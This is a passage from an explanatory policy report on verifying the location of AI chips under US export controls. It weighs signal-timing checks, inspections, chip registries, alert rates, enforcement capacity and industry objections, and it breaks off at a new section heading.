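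The unsigned paper proposes requiring owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that a chip stands out if it stops responding to location checks without explanation. This works only if compliant owners' chips rarely stop responding for long, and nobody has published figures on how often that happens.

Chips already smuggled into China will probably never receive the update, and some products fall outside the location checks for other reasons. Rajaraman and colleagues report that in October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over an alleged scheme to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. The servers contained H100s, older A100s and two models of gaming card. The A100 lacks some of the H100's secure-boot hardware, and the June amendment would probably not cover the gaming cards.

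### Chips rented from abroad

A restricted user can rent a chip that passes every location check. Hoefer notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The unsigned paper leaves remote use to other controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the November rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. If location checks make smuggling more expensive, some Chinese buyers will probably switch to renting, so the value of the checks depends partly on how well that rule works.

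### Resellers, smuggling rings and states

IAPS divides adversaries by how much they can spend and how much they fear discovery. American technology companies are at one end, with little to gain and a great deal to lose if caught. International shell companies will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid detection. Hostile states are at the other end and may not care whether anyone finds out.

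Small resellers are hard to classify in this scheme. They have little money or technical skill, but a reseller that hides behind a disposable company has less to fear from punishment than a large firm does. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* estimates that setting up a shell company online can cost as little as a few thousand dollars and take hours or days.

No published study rates every weakness against all three. The ratings here follow from the costs and skills involved.

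| Weakness | Small reseller | Smuggling ring | State | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion in transit, or keeping chips offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Even for one chip |
| Added delay near a border | Yes, with an approved site nearby | Yes | Yes | Even for one chip |
| Relay through a loosely timed check | Possibly | Yes | Yes | For a small batch |
| Private fibre | Too expensive | Yes | Yes | For hundreds of chips |
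| Extracted keys | No | Only with a cheap method | Plausibly | At scale, once the method exists |
| Compromised landmarks | No | Possibly, with hired hackers | Yes | At scale |
| Firmware flaw | Only if someone sells a ready-made tool | Possibly | Yes | At scale |
| Remote rental | Yes, as a broker | Yes | Yes | For any amount of computing |

A private fibre line costs much less per chip when more chips share it. At IAPS's highest estimate, the line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost $11,700 a month per chip if ten chips shared it, and $117 a month per chip if 1,000 did. With ten chips, the line would cost more than the chips themselves within three months, based on the price of roughly $32,000 a chip used in Epoch AI's customs estimate.

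A smuggling ring moving hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware could afford a technical attack, but it would have no reason to pay for one if it could unplug the chips and face no consequences. Such attacks become attractive only when officials follow up on chips that stop responding. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, describes chips reaching China through university purchases, transshipment in South-East Asia and a company with a complicated ownership structure. None of these routes depends on a technical attack, because nobody is yet checking where the chips are.

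A chip registry would make large-scale spoofing harder. IAPS argues that a smuggler who faked locations would need a large number of chips and would have to register them close to where they really were. Officials could look closely at a large order for a small town on the Chinese border. A smuggling ring could still register its chips in Johor and take them offline after a few months.

A state could use every method in the table, and could spread the cost of a key-extraction laboratory over tens of thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses monitoring chips with separate devices, such as sensors, cameras and tamper-proof enclosures, instead of relying on security features inside the chips. Other governments could design these devices for security from the start and add them to existing chips, but only where the state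 gave them access.

### Is an evadable check worth having?

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warned that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and have received "insufficient attention to date". It still concluded that the checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but exactly how much was "unknowable".

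IAPS argued in 2024 that "something is better than nothing". It compared location checks to a spam filter, which stops most crude attempts even though skilled senders get through. Some smugglers would make mistakes, and even a state that did not fear discovery would have to build its spoofing system and keep it running. Avellar and Grunewald also argue in their 2026 paper that a check people can evade is still useful if evasion is burdensome enough.

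The two groups disagree less about the technology than about how far it can be relied on. IAPS is probably right about careless smugglers, since the known schemes relied on false paperwork rather than engineering. But a location check examines only the chips that respond, so a smuggler who unplugs the chips faces consequences only if officials act on the missing responses.

Evasion matters more if the checks replace some existing controls than if they only add to them. An imperfect check added to existing controls costs some money and produces some leads. But Cotton presented his bill partly as a way to approve larger shipments, and if officials approve more exports because they trust the checks, every weakness in the checks lets more chips through. O'Gara and colleagues think regulators might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before relaxing export controls. Regulators have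 little basis for that confidence yet, because no attempts to fool the H100 prototype have been published.

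## How do location checks compare with inspections and other methods?

Signal timing can check every connected chip each day at little cost, but it can't find a chip that has stopped responding. An inspector can look for that chip, though only in one building at a time. Most other methods depend on cameras, software or receivers that the chip's owner controls, so they work well only if the owner is honest.

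The two fullest comparisons come from CSET and from Avellar and Grunewald. Both recommend using timing for routine checks and having inspectors follow up anything suspicious. They disagree about some of the other methods, most sharply about requiring owners to mail back a random selection of their chips.

### CSET's four criteria

CSET divides the options into five categories: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning such as GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing. To pass, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Applied to chips, these words mean roughly the following:

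- **Verifiable:** someone other than the owner can confirm the result.
- **Accurate:** the result can distinguish a permitted place from a forbidden one.
- **Secure:** a dishonest owner cannot easily fake the result.
- **Repeatable:** officials can check the same chip again later.

Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. CSET considers the other methods not secure enough, and also faults some of them on verifiability or accuracy.

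The likely reason is that the owner does not supply the crucial evidence in an inspection or a timing check. An inspector chooses which rack to open and sees the hardware in person. A landmark measures the delay with its own clock, and the chip signs its reply with a key that the owner can't normally read. But in a video inspection the owner's staff may hold the camera, and a GPS receiver would sit in the owner's building.

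The table sets these verdicts beside the effectiveness ratings from Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Avellar and Grunewald | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Replicas and forged labels | High | Passes |
| Signal timing | That a connected chip is near a landmark | Chips that never answer | High | Passes |
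| Random return of chips | That the owner can produce a particular chip quickly | Swapped labels, or chips rushed back from elsewhere | High | Fails on security |
| Video inspection | What a camera sees | Staged or AI-generated pictures | Medium | Fails on security |
| Inventory software | Which chips the owner's system reports | The owner runs the system | Not rated | Fails on security |
| GPS | An exact position, if the signal is genuine | Poor reception indoors and false signals | Not rated | Fails on security |
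| Network-based geolocation | Which network a chip seems to use | Traffic sent through another country | Not rated | Fails on security |
| Export documents | Who should have received the chips | Forgery | Low | Not rated |
| Trackers hidden in shipments | Where a crate goes | Removal and false signals | Not rated | Not rated |
| Neighbouring machines | That a group of machines is still together | Moving the whole group | Not rated | Not rated |

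### What an inspector can miss

In the inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe, the data centre first sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its delivery records. Inspectors then visit to count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample and take photographs stamped with the time and place. Without a reliable list, they can't tell whether a particular chip is missing, but they could still notice that a building is too small for the thousands of chips supposedly in it.

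A smuggler can prepare for an inspection. The 2026 Super Micro indictment of three men, including an executive and another senior employee, describes an alleged example. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the real servers had already gone to China, and the conspirators allegedly replaced them with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

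An inspector who only counted servers and read their labels could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, checking labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment runs. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a sample of chips and request a cryptographic attestation from each. A replica can't produce the signature itself, and the inspector could prevent it from fetching one from the real chip in China by disconnecting the server from the outside network during the test.

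Inspections work best when they use the same chip keys as a timing check. They also burden honest customers more than any other method. Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking location and class only on-site inspection as "invasive", because strangers enter the building and may see confidential equipment or records.

Inspections can also miss activity at sites that inspectors don't visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied heavily on visits to particular facilities. The agency later began to use everything it knew about a country to decide what to inspect. Similarly, chip inspectors might establish that a site in Johor is missing 300 servers, but they would need other evidence to find where they went.

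### Inspection by video

A video inspection lets an auditor check a data centre without travelling there. Avellar and Grunewald describe one version with fixed cameras and another in which staff walk around with a camera while the auditor tells them where to point it. The auditor might ask them to open a certain rack or hold up a code, which would make it harder to pass off a recording as live video.

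Inspectors have long used fixed cameras in arms control. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, giving it a cryptographic identity, and sending the pictures over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. Laser scanners could also create a virtual fence around the servers, so anyone faking the evidence would have to deceive several sensors at once.

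These measures address real-time deepfakes, which could make an empty rack appear full. They do much less against a physical replica, because a sticker that a visitor would mistake for the real one looks the same on camera. Verifying the camera's identity shows which device took the pictures, but not where it was. That requires verifying the camera's location, which raises the same problem as verifying the chips' location.

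Equipment is another difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald found that cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not commercially available. They identified an off-the-shelf model with built-in digital certificates but could not confirm that it stamps its pictures with the time and place.

The "medium" rating seems about right, because the method can expose a careless reseller but a sophisticated one could fool it. CSET requires a method to be secure, so it rejects video altogether because of the same weakness.

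### How many chips should officials check?

Officials do not have to check every chip to discover a large diversion. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and officials check *n* chips independently at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

**1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>**

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all 300 checks land on chips that are still there is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so officials have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

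| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling is attractive to a small agency because the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. The same 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. At Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose equipment Nvidia catalogued, about 50,000 of 136,000 processors were unaccounted for. Ten random checks would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

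The calculation assumes that officials draw chips from the whole population, but inspectors choose sites. In a population of 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, one dishonest owner might have sold everything and the other 99 nothing. Again, 1 per cent of the chips are missing. If inspectors pick three sites at random and check 100 chips at each, they still make 300 checks but have only a 3 per cent chance of visiting the dishonest owner. Timing checks avoid this problem because a landmark can challenge chips at every site without anyone travelling. Inspectors can improve their odds by following up tips or failed timing checks.

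A chip may also be missing because it failed and was replaced, not because it was smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, almost 1 per cent would be gone after two years. If owners did not report replacements, officials looking for a 1 per cent diversion could mistake discarded chips for smuggled ones.

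### Asking for a chip back

The same arithmetic applies to random returns, which don't require sending out inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a chip registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. A missed deadline or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation.

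The deadline is meant to prove that the chip was already in the country, but whether it does so depends on who has the chip. A reseller that sold an H200 to a stranger in Shenzhen would struggle to recover it in two days. A Chinese company running its own diverted chips could return one in time much more easily, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours.

Sampling even helps this second kind of smuggler, because few of the chips requested would be diverted ones. If 1 per cent of chips are missing, 300 requests will on average include only three missing chips. Flying three chips back would be a small expense for someone who had smuggled a thousand. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records would make it harder to disguise where a chip was sent from, but the owner could still carry the chip into Malaysia and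 post it there.

The owner might also send a replica or a different chip with the right serial number stuck on it. Embassy staff would need training to spot these tricks, secure storage, and probably a compatible server to authenticate the chip. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the administrative burden and suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

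Honest owners would lose little if they had to hand over 300 chips a year from a population of 100,000. That is 0.3 per cent, somewhat less than the share ordinary faults already remove, and BIS could lend replacements. With only 10,000 chips, however, the same 300 requests would remove several times as many as faults do.

Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections by post "high", while CSET rejects them as insufficiently secure. CSET's argument is stronger if the adversary is a state or a company with its own data centre in China. But requiring randomly chosen chips to be posted back could still work very well against small resellers, who appear in many known smuggling routes.

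### GPS and network records

IAPS acknowledges that GPS can locate a chip much more precisely than signal timing can, but considers GPS easier to spoof.

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. It only receives signals, so imitations, or real signals replayed with altered delays, can make it report a false position. When a check instead times signals between the chip and a server, added delay can only make the chip look farther away. A rooftop antenna would improve poor GPS reception in a data centre, but the owner would control the cable to the chip and could send false signals through it.

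*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) demonstrated attacks costing less than $50 that falsified locations in applications combining satellite positioning with databases of Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile and internet networks. The experiments tested general location services, not AI chips, but they show that adding a second source of location data does not help much if an attacker can falsify both.

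GPS would also require new hardware. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon recalls a 2020 study of adding location tracking to a $2 microcontroller. Tracking would have raised the price to $5, partly because final programming and testing would have needed secure rooms. An extra $3 would be trivial on an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The more serious objection is that adding receivers to new chips would not help locate the chips customers already own.

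Network-based geolocation, which CSET calls "topology-based", infers a chip's location from the networks it connects to. For example, an internet address registered to a Malaysian provider suggests that a machine is in Malaysia. The method is cheap and could catch a smuggler who took no precautions, but without timing measurements, a simple relay in Johor would defeat it.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

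Of these methods, only hidden trackers and export documents follow chips between the factory and the data centre. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments, according to an August 2025 Reuters report reproduced in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the authorities did this only for shipments under investigation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) lists Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers whose products were involved.

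A hidden tracker can show investigators the warehouse where a smuggler repacks the servers, and help them build a case against everyone who handles the shipment.

Shipment trackers depend on secrecy, so it would be hard to make them a routine condition of export. If smugglers knew that every crate contained a tracker, they would search for it, and a tracker stays with the packaging unless it is hidden inside the server. Trackers that use GPS also share its weaknesses, including spoofing. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves stealing data center equipment have spoofed GPS signals. Trackers are therefore best for following a suspicious shipment, while timing checks and inspections are better for chips in use.

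### Inventory software and neighbouring machines

Inventory software reports which chips an owner has, and usually their condition and how heavily they are used. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, also lets customers prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make the tool mandatory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

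CSET's security objection applies to any inventory system that relies on unverified reports from the owner's computer. Altered software could keep listing a server months after it was removed. A tool that also timed replies signed inside the chip would count as signal timing and avoid much of this problem. It is therefore hard to judge a tool's security from the label "inventory software" alone.

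In another scheme, machines monitor one another. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a system in which each machine regularly contacts its neighbours. If someone removes one, the others detect its absence, so a smuggler would have to move the whole "neighborhood" to avoid detection.

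Timing checks would probably work better between neighbouring machines than across the internet, because traffic inside a building avoids most of the unpredictable delays. A reply within ten microseconds would put two machines at most 1.5 km apart. But as Tehranipoor says, these checks show only that the machines are together, not where they are. A company that diverted an entire cluster on its way from the factory would pass every check.

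If chips could verify that they were near one another, a landmark or an inspector could establish where the group was. For example, if 1,000 chips in Johor passed this check and an inspector confirmed where a few of them were, the rest would probably be there too. This could help at sites that keep their chips off the internet for security, although someone would still have to collect the results. The scheme would need to allow for repairs and legitimate moves between buildings, and guard against an owner who extracted the machines' keys and used them to imitate machines that were no longer there.

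### Why the two reports rate methods differently

The assessments differ partly because they measure different things. CSET checks whether a method meets a minimum standard on all four criteria. Avellar and Grunewald grade how reliably the method would detect a violation, and separately rate how established it is and how much access it needs. A method with an obvious weakness can therefore get a "medium" from them and still fall short of CSET's standard.

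Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that could start within about a year. They would combine continuous timing checks with periodic video confirmation, and add visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. CSET instead recommends that companies initially choose their own method while industry tests the options. Feldgoise told Tavenner that companies should be able to choose only from methods that pass all four criteria. This restriction is sensible because a company choosing a single method has an incentive to pick the weakest.

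Avellar and Grunewald's "high" ratings deserve some caution. They define "high" as difficult to evade for resellers, companies using intermediaries, and well-resourced groups linked to states. Yet they describe how an adversary could defeat a timing check with private fibre or compromised landmarks, and how conspirators allegedly deceived inspectors with replicas. They say the ratings are their own judgement, not the result of tests. On their scale, timing is the only method that rates high without requiring access to the owner's premises or confidential data.

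### What timing and inspections cost

Drawing on the IAPS study, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for signal timing would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. IAPS's own summary gives a much lower total for a software-only scheme, less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That total can't include a landmark network at the prices above, so the larger figures are safer for budgeting.

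R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which criticises chip tracking, reports that CSET expects a network to need 39 to 500 landmark servers. At the same $25,000 each, 39 servers would cost just under $1 million a year. The low end would suit a test that only has to show a chip is not in China, using servers in well-placed cities. The high end would let more chips in permitted locations pass despite slow connections.

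The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten extra employees, who would cost about $2.4 million a year, almost the same as 100 landmarks. Even the most expensive network would cost no more than about 390 chips at $32,000 each, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers divert more than 200,000 chips a year.

These sums leave out some costs. According to R Street Institute, CSET compared three places to put the software that signs a chip's replies. Ordinary software would be the cheapest but least secure option. Hardware would be the most secure but would leave out chips already sold. CSET chose firmware as a compromise. R Street Institute objects that this would open a new network path into the part of the chip that protects customers' data, making that data easier to attack. Testing the firmware thoroughly and repairing any flaws found later could cost much more than writing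 it.

CSET describes the overall cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". To compare timing with inspections, its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET expects timing's advantage to grow in the long term as companies deploy more chips.

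The main reason is that a landmark network costs roughly the same whether it checks 100,000 chips or a million, while inspectors have to make another visit for each new site. The most expensive network would cost $125 a year per chip for 100,000 chips and $12.50 for a million.

Inspections might cost less than location checks if there are few sites to visit. By a rough calculation, if officials visited 1,000 sites once a year, each visit would have to cost less than $2,500 for inspections to be cheaper than the least expensive IAPS network, and less than $12,500 to be cheaper than the most expensive. With only 100 large sites, those limits would rise to $25,000 and $125,000, and inspectors could probably stay within them. But with yearly visits, smuggling could go undetected for months, and inspectors would check only a sample of the chips. CSET found no scenario in which inspections were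 the better option, a stronger conclusion than this calculation supports. That finding probably depends on the researchers' assumptions about the price of a visit, the number of sites and the share of diverted chips that each method finds.

Running millions of scenarios shows that a conclusion holds over a wide range of inputs, but a mistaken assumption shared by all of them would affect every result. One important assumption is how to count a chip that stops responding. If silence counts as a detection, timing checks detect nearly every chip that a smuggler unplugs. If only a confirmed diversion counts, someone has to visit the site, and the comparison should include that visit in the cost of timing checks.

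Investigating false alarms could cost nearly as much as the most expensive landmark network. If there were a million chips in permitted locations and one in a thousand failed its check each month, officials would have 12,000 false alarms a year to investigate. At $1,000 each, the investigations would cost $12 million a year.

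## Who would run the checks and act on a failure?

A location check can show that a chip is within 300 km of Singapore, but that is useful only if someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. Someone must also run the servers, sort the alerts, investigate the suspicious ones and punish offenders. CSET recommends making one body responsible for tracking each chip through every resale and having an independent operator run the servers. BIS would still have to act on the results, and its head says the agency already has more leads than it can handle.

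### Each seller, or one body for every chip

If every seller had to check the chips it sold, Nvidia, a server builder, a distributor and a reseller might all share responsibility for one chip at a cloud company in Johor, and perhaps only the reseller would know the company's address. If the cloud company resold the servers a year later, all four sellers might never hear about it.

Sellers also have reasons not to investigate too closely, because reporting a diversion could lose them a customer and create evidence of what they knew. Making the current owner responsible would be worse, because the owner may be the smuggler.

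CSET would instead have a single entity know each chip's intended location, verify it and report any discrepancy, no matter how often the chip changed hands. It names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates.

BIS has the legal powers but few staff, and some foreign data centres would not want a US government server contacting their machines. Chip designers have the technical knowledge, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that they set up the landmark network. Nvidia plans to make its own checks compulsory for foreign cloud companies, though Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date. But a designer would have a conflict of interest, because it would be informing on its own customers. To avoid this, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks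 and the servers that collect the reports.

An independent operator could have a conflict of interest too, depending on who pays it. If chipmakers could choose their own operator, operators might compete by raising fewer alerts. BIS could appoint one operator, fund it through a flat fee on every chip, and test it by secretly moving a few chips. A yearly fee of $12.50 on each of a million chips would pay for the most expensive landmark network that IAPS considered, but not for staff to follow up on alerts. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no certification scheme for outside auditors, so it would also have to create one.

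### A trial before a mandate

CSET proposes a trial period in which companies would choose their own methods. BIS could then mandate whichever worked best or continue to let companies choose.

The main argument for a trial is that nobody has published how often chips in permitted places would fail a timing check. If BIS set a time limit now, it might discover later that thousands of honest owners could not meet it. But smuggling would continue during the trial. BIS would also learn little if every company measured something different, so it should at least require all of them to report how many chips passed, failed or did not respond, and how long it took to explain each failure.

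BIS could start a central record of chips immediately, because it would need one whichever method it eventually chose.

### What a chip registry would contain

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which officials could compare with other reports to find inconsistencies. To support location checks, it would need more fields. One possible design is:

| Field | Who would update it |
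|---|---|
| Serial number, model and public key | Chip manufacturer |
| Server containing the chip | Server builder, then whoever repairs it |
| Owner and user | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer |
| Authorised location and any licence | Registry operator, from BIS records and sellers' filings |
| Status: in transit, in use, under repair or scrapped | Owner |
| Date and result of the last location check | Registry operator, automatically |
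| Previous owners and locations | Registry operator, automatically |

Resale is the hardest event to record. If a company in Johor sold 100 servers to a buyer in Bangkok, the registry could handle it like this:

1. The seller reports the buyer's name and the new address.
2. The operator screens the buyer and confirms that the parties have any licence they need.
3. The operator marks the chips as in transit and sets a deadline for their arrival.
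4. The buyer installs the servers, and the chips answer a landmark near Bangkok.
5. The operator makes the buyer responsible for the chips. Until then, the seller has to account for them.

The last step would give the seller a reason to make sure the buyer was genuine. If the seller reported nothing, the registry would still list the chips in Johor. The chips would respond from somewhere else or stop responding, so the operator could detect a problem without the seller's help but might not learn where the chips had gone.

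Avellar and Grunewald warn that a registry that included resales between foreign companies would need resellers and foreign governments to cooperate, and that some countries may not. Nvidia could require a chip's first buyer to register any resale, but it would have no contract with the next buyer.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a more modest proposal. Exporters would have a month to tell BIS about any foreign change of location or ownership involving more than 100 items in entry 4A090, which covers computers containing advanced chips. That would mean less paperwork, but the rule would not cover a sale of exactly 100 eight-chip servers, whose chips would be worth about $26 million at $32,000 each.

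### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The servers for a registry are cheap, but every chip owner would have to spend time reporting repairs and resales, keeping the firmware current and answering questions about failed checks. A large cloud company could automate much of this, while a university with 50 chips might have to do it by hand.

A timing check does not need to reveal what a chip is computing. Data centre operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, which probably reveal more about its work than its rough location does.

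The registry is more sensitive than the check because it would show how many chips each company had, where they were and when the company was expanding. Competitors would value that information, and a hostile government could use it to choose targets for spying or sabotage. The operator could limit the damage from a leak by keeping addresses separate from the landmark servers and sending BIS only the records of chips that failed. BIS could request other records during an investigation.

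Foreign customers may still object. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that worries about built-in monitoring and US oversight could lead buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to seek other suppliers. An independent operator would only partly reassure them, since it would still report to BIS.

### How many alerts would be real?

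Suppose the registry lists a million chips, and smugglers have diverted 2 per cent of them. The check flags 90 per cent of the diverted chips. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, perhaps because of slow connections.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Other chips | 980,000 | 9,800 | 970,200 |
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 27,800 | 972,200 |

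About 65 per cent of the 27,800 alerts are correct. That is excellent for an investigator looking for leads, but far too low to justify automatic punishment, because more than a third of the flagged chips are where they should be.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common smuggling is. If smugglers had diverted only 0.2 per cent of the chips, the same check would produce 1,800 real alerts and 9,980 false ones, so only 15 per cent would be real. So if location checks deterred most smuggling, each remaining alert would be weaker evidence of it.

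Requiring a chip to fail the check on two different days would reduce false alarms. If errors on the two days were independent, false alarms would fall from 9,800 to 98, and 16,200 real alerts would remain. The actual reduction would be smaller because a badly configured firewall could cause a failure on both days.

### Chips that do not answer

The example assumes that the check can flag 90 per cent of diverted chips, but a careful smuggler would keep the chips offline. The operator would then catch them only by treating a chip's failure to respond as a possible violation.

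A missing reply is harder to interpret than a reply from the wrong place. The chip may be switched off, broken, in a warehouse, or at a site that its owner isolates for security. The landmark server may also be at fault. R Street Institute warns that attackers could overwhelm the landmark servers with traffic, which would make compliant chips appear unresponsive and could hide a diverted chip among them.

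Suppose all 20,000 diverted chips are silent, along with 5 per cent of the others in a given month. The operator would have 69,000 silent chips, 29 per cent of them diverted. It could give owners two weeks to reconnect their chips or explain the silence. If that resolved 95 per cent of the innocent cases and none of the diversions, 22,450 chips would remain, 89 per cent of them diverted. The 5 and 95 per cent figures are invented, but they show that a deadline matters because it would lead honest owners to account for most of their silent chips.

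The House committee's March text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, would allow this approach. Its reporting rule covers any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once a reasonable time for repairs has passed.

A smuggler could meet the deadline with a false excuse. The simplest is that the chips broke and were scrapped. The operator could ask to see the broken chips and could compare the claim with normal failure rates. One American supercomputing centre recorded a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so a claim to have scrapped 2,000 would justify a visit.

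### Could BIS handle the work?

BIS is growing, but from a small base. Kessler (2026), who heads the agency, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Kessler also gave the enforcement figures below, and the agency-wide budget comes from Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The last two rows divide the 27,800 alerts among the staff.

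| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget for enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Alerts per enforcement position | 93 | 42 |
| Alerts per official overseas | 1,112 | 428 |

The administration's request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress may not fund the full request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, $36 million less than the administration requested but still a large increase.

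Dividing alerts by staff exaggerates the work in one way, because chips sit together in data centres and an official can investigate hundreds of alerts in one visit. If the 27,800 alerts came from 500 sites, each of the 25 overseas officials would have 20 sites to visit. With 65 officials, each would have about eight. That is manageable for a single round of checks, but the same people also investigate every other kind of controlled export. The agency also has new licensing work. CyberScoop reports that companies with pending or continuing sales to the five countries in the November rule have 90 days to get licences.

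The operator could repeat failed checks and collect owners' explanations before sending anything to BIS. Without this sorting, extra alerts might only lengthen BIS's queue. Accredited auditors could make routine visits, and BIS would keep the decisions that need government authority, such as refusing a licence or imposing a fine.

### Penalties without a kill switch

Without a kill switch, officials and companies could still do the following after a failed check:

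- The operator could warn every major seller about the customer. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security says that companies may not go ahead with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.
- Sellers could refuse to supply more chips. If they all received the same warning, the customer would find it harder to buy from another distributor.
- Manufacturers could withdraw repairs, spare parts and software updates. But without updates, the chips would also miss any improvements to the location check.
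- BIS could refuse new licences or attach stricter conditions to them.
- BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security interests, even if it had not broken the export rules.
- BIS could fine the people responsible, and the Justice Department could prosecute them.

Losing access to new chips would hurt a cloud company that planned to grow, but it would matter much less to a shell company that its owners had set up for one purchase and could cheaply replace.

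The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who runs BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress that this is too low to deter offenders, and contrasted it with the roughly $1.2 million available for each violation of the arms-export rules. But the fixed sum hardly matters for AI chips, because at $32,000 a chip, twice the value of a sale exceeds $374,000 once it includes six chips. The chances of catching a smuggler and collecting the fine probably matter more.

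CNAS wrote in June 2025 that chip smuggling had rarely led to civil or criminal penalties. BIS has since become much tougher. Kessler says its fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the largest settlements Kessler lists concern chipmaking equipment and design software rather than smuggled AI chips. Peters mentions a smaller case that is closer to what a failed location check might reveal, in which BIS fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List.

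## Why has the chip industry resisted, and what has it conceded?

Chipmakers and their trade associations have raised four main objections to location mandates. They argue that tracking would make chips less secure, that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, that nobody has proved the technology at scale, and that honest customers would bear the burden.

Nvidia's own actions have since undercut some of this. On 30 November 2026, during the Megaspeed scandal, it said it would require foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out its chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. That is a real concession, but the requirement covers far fewer buyers than a law could, and Nvidia decides how strictly to apply it.

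### Would tracking make chips less secure?

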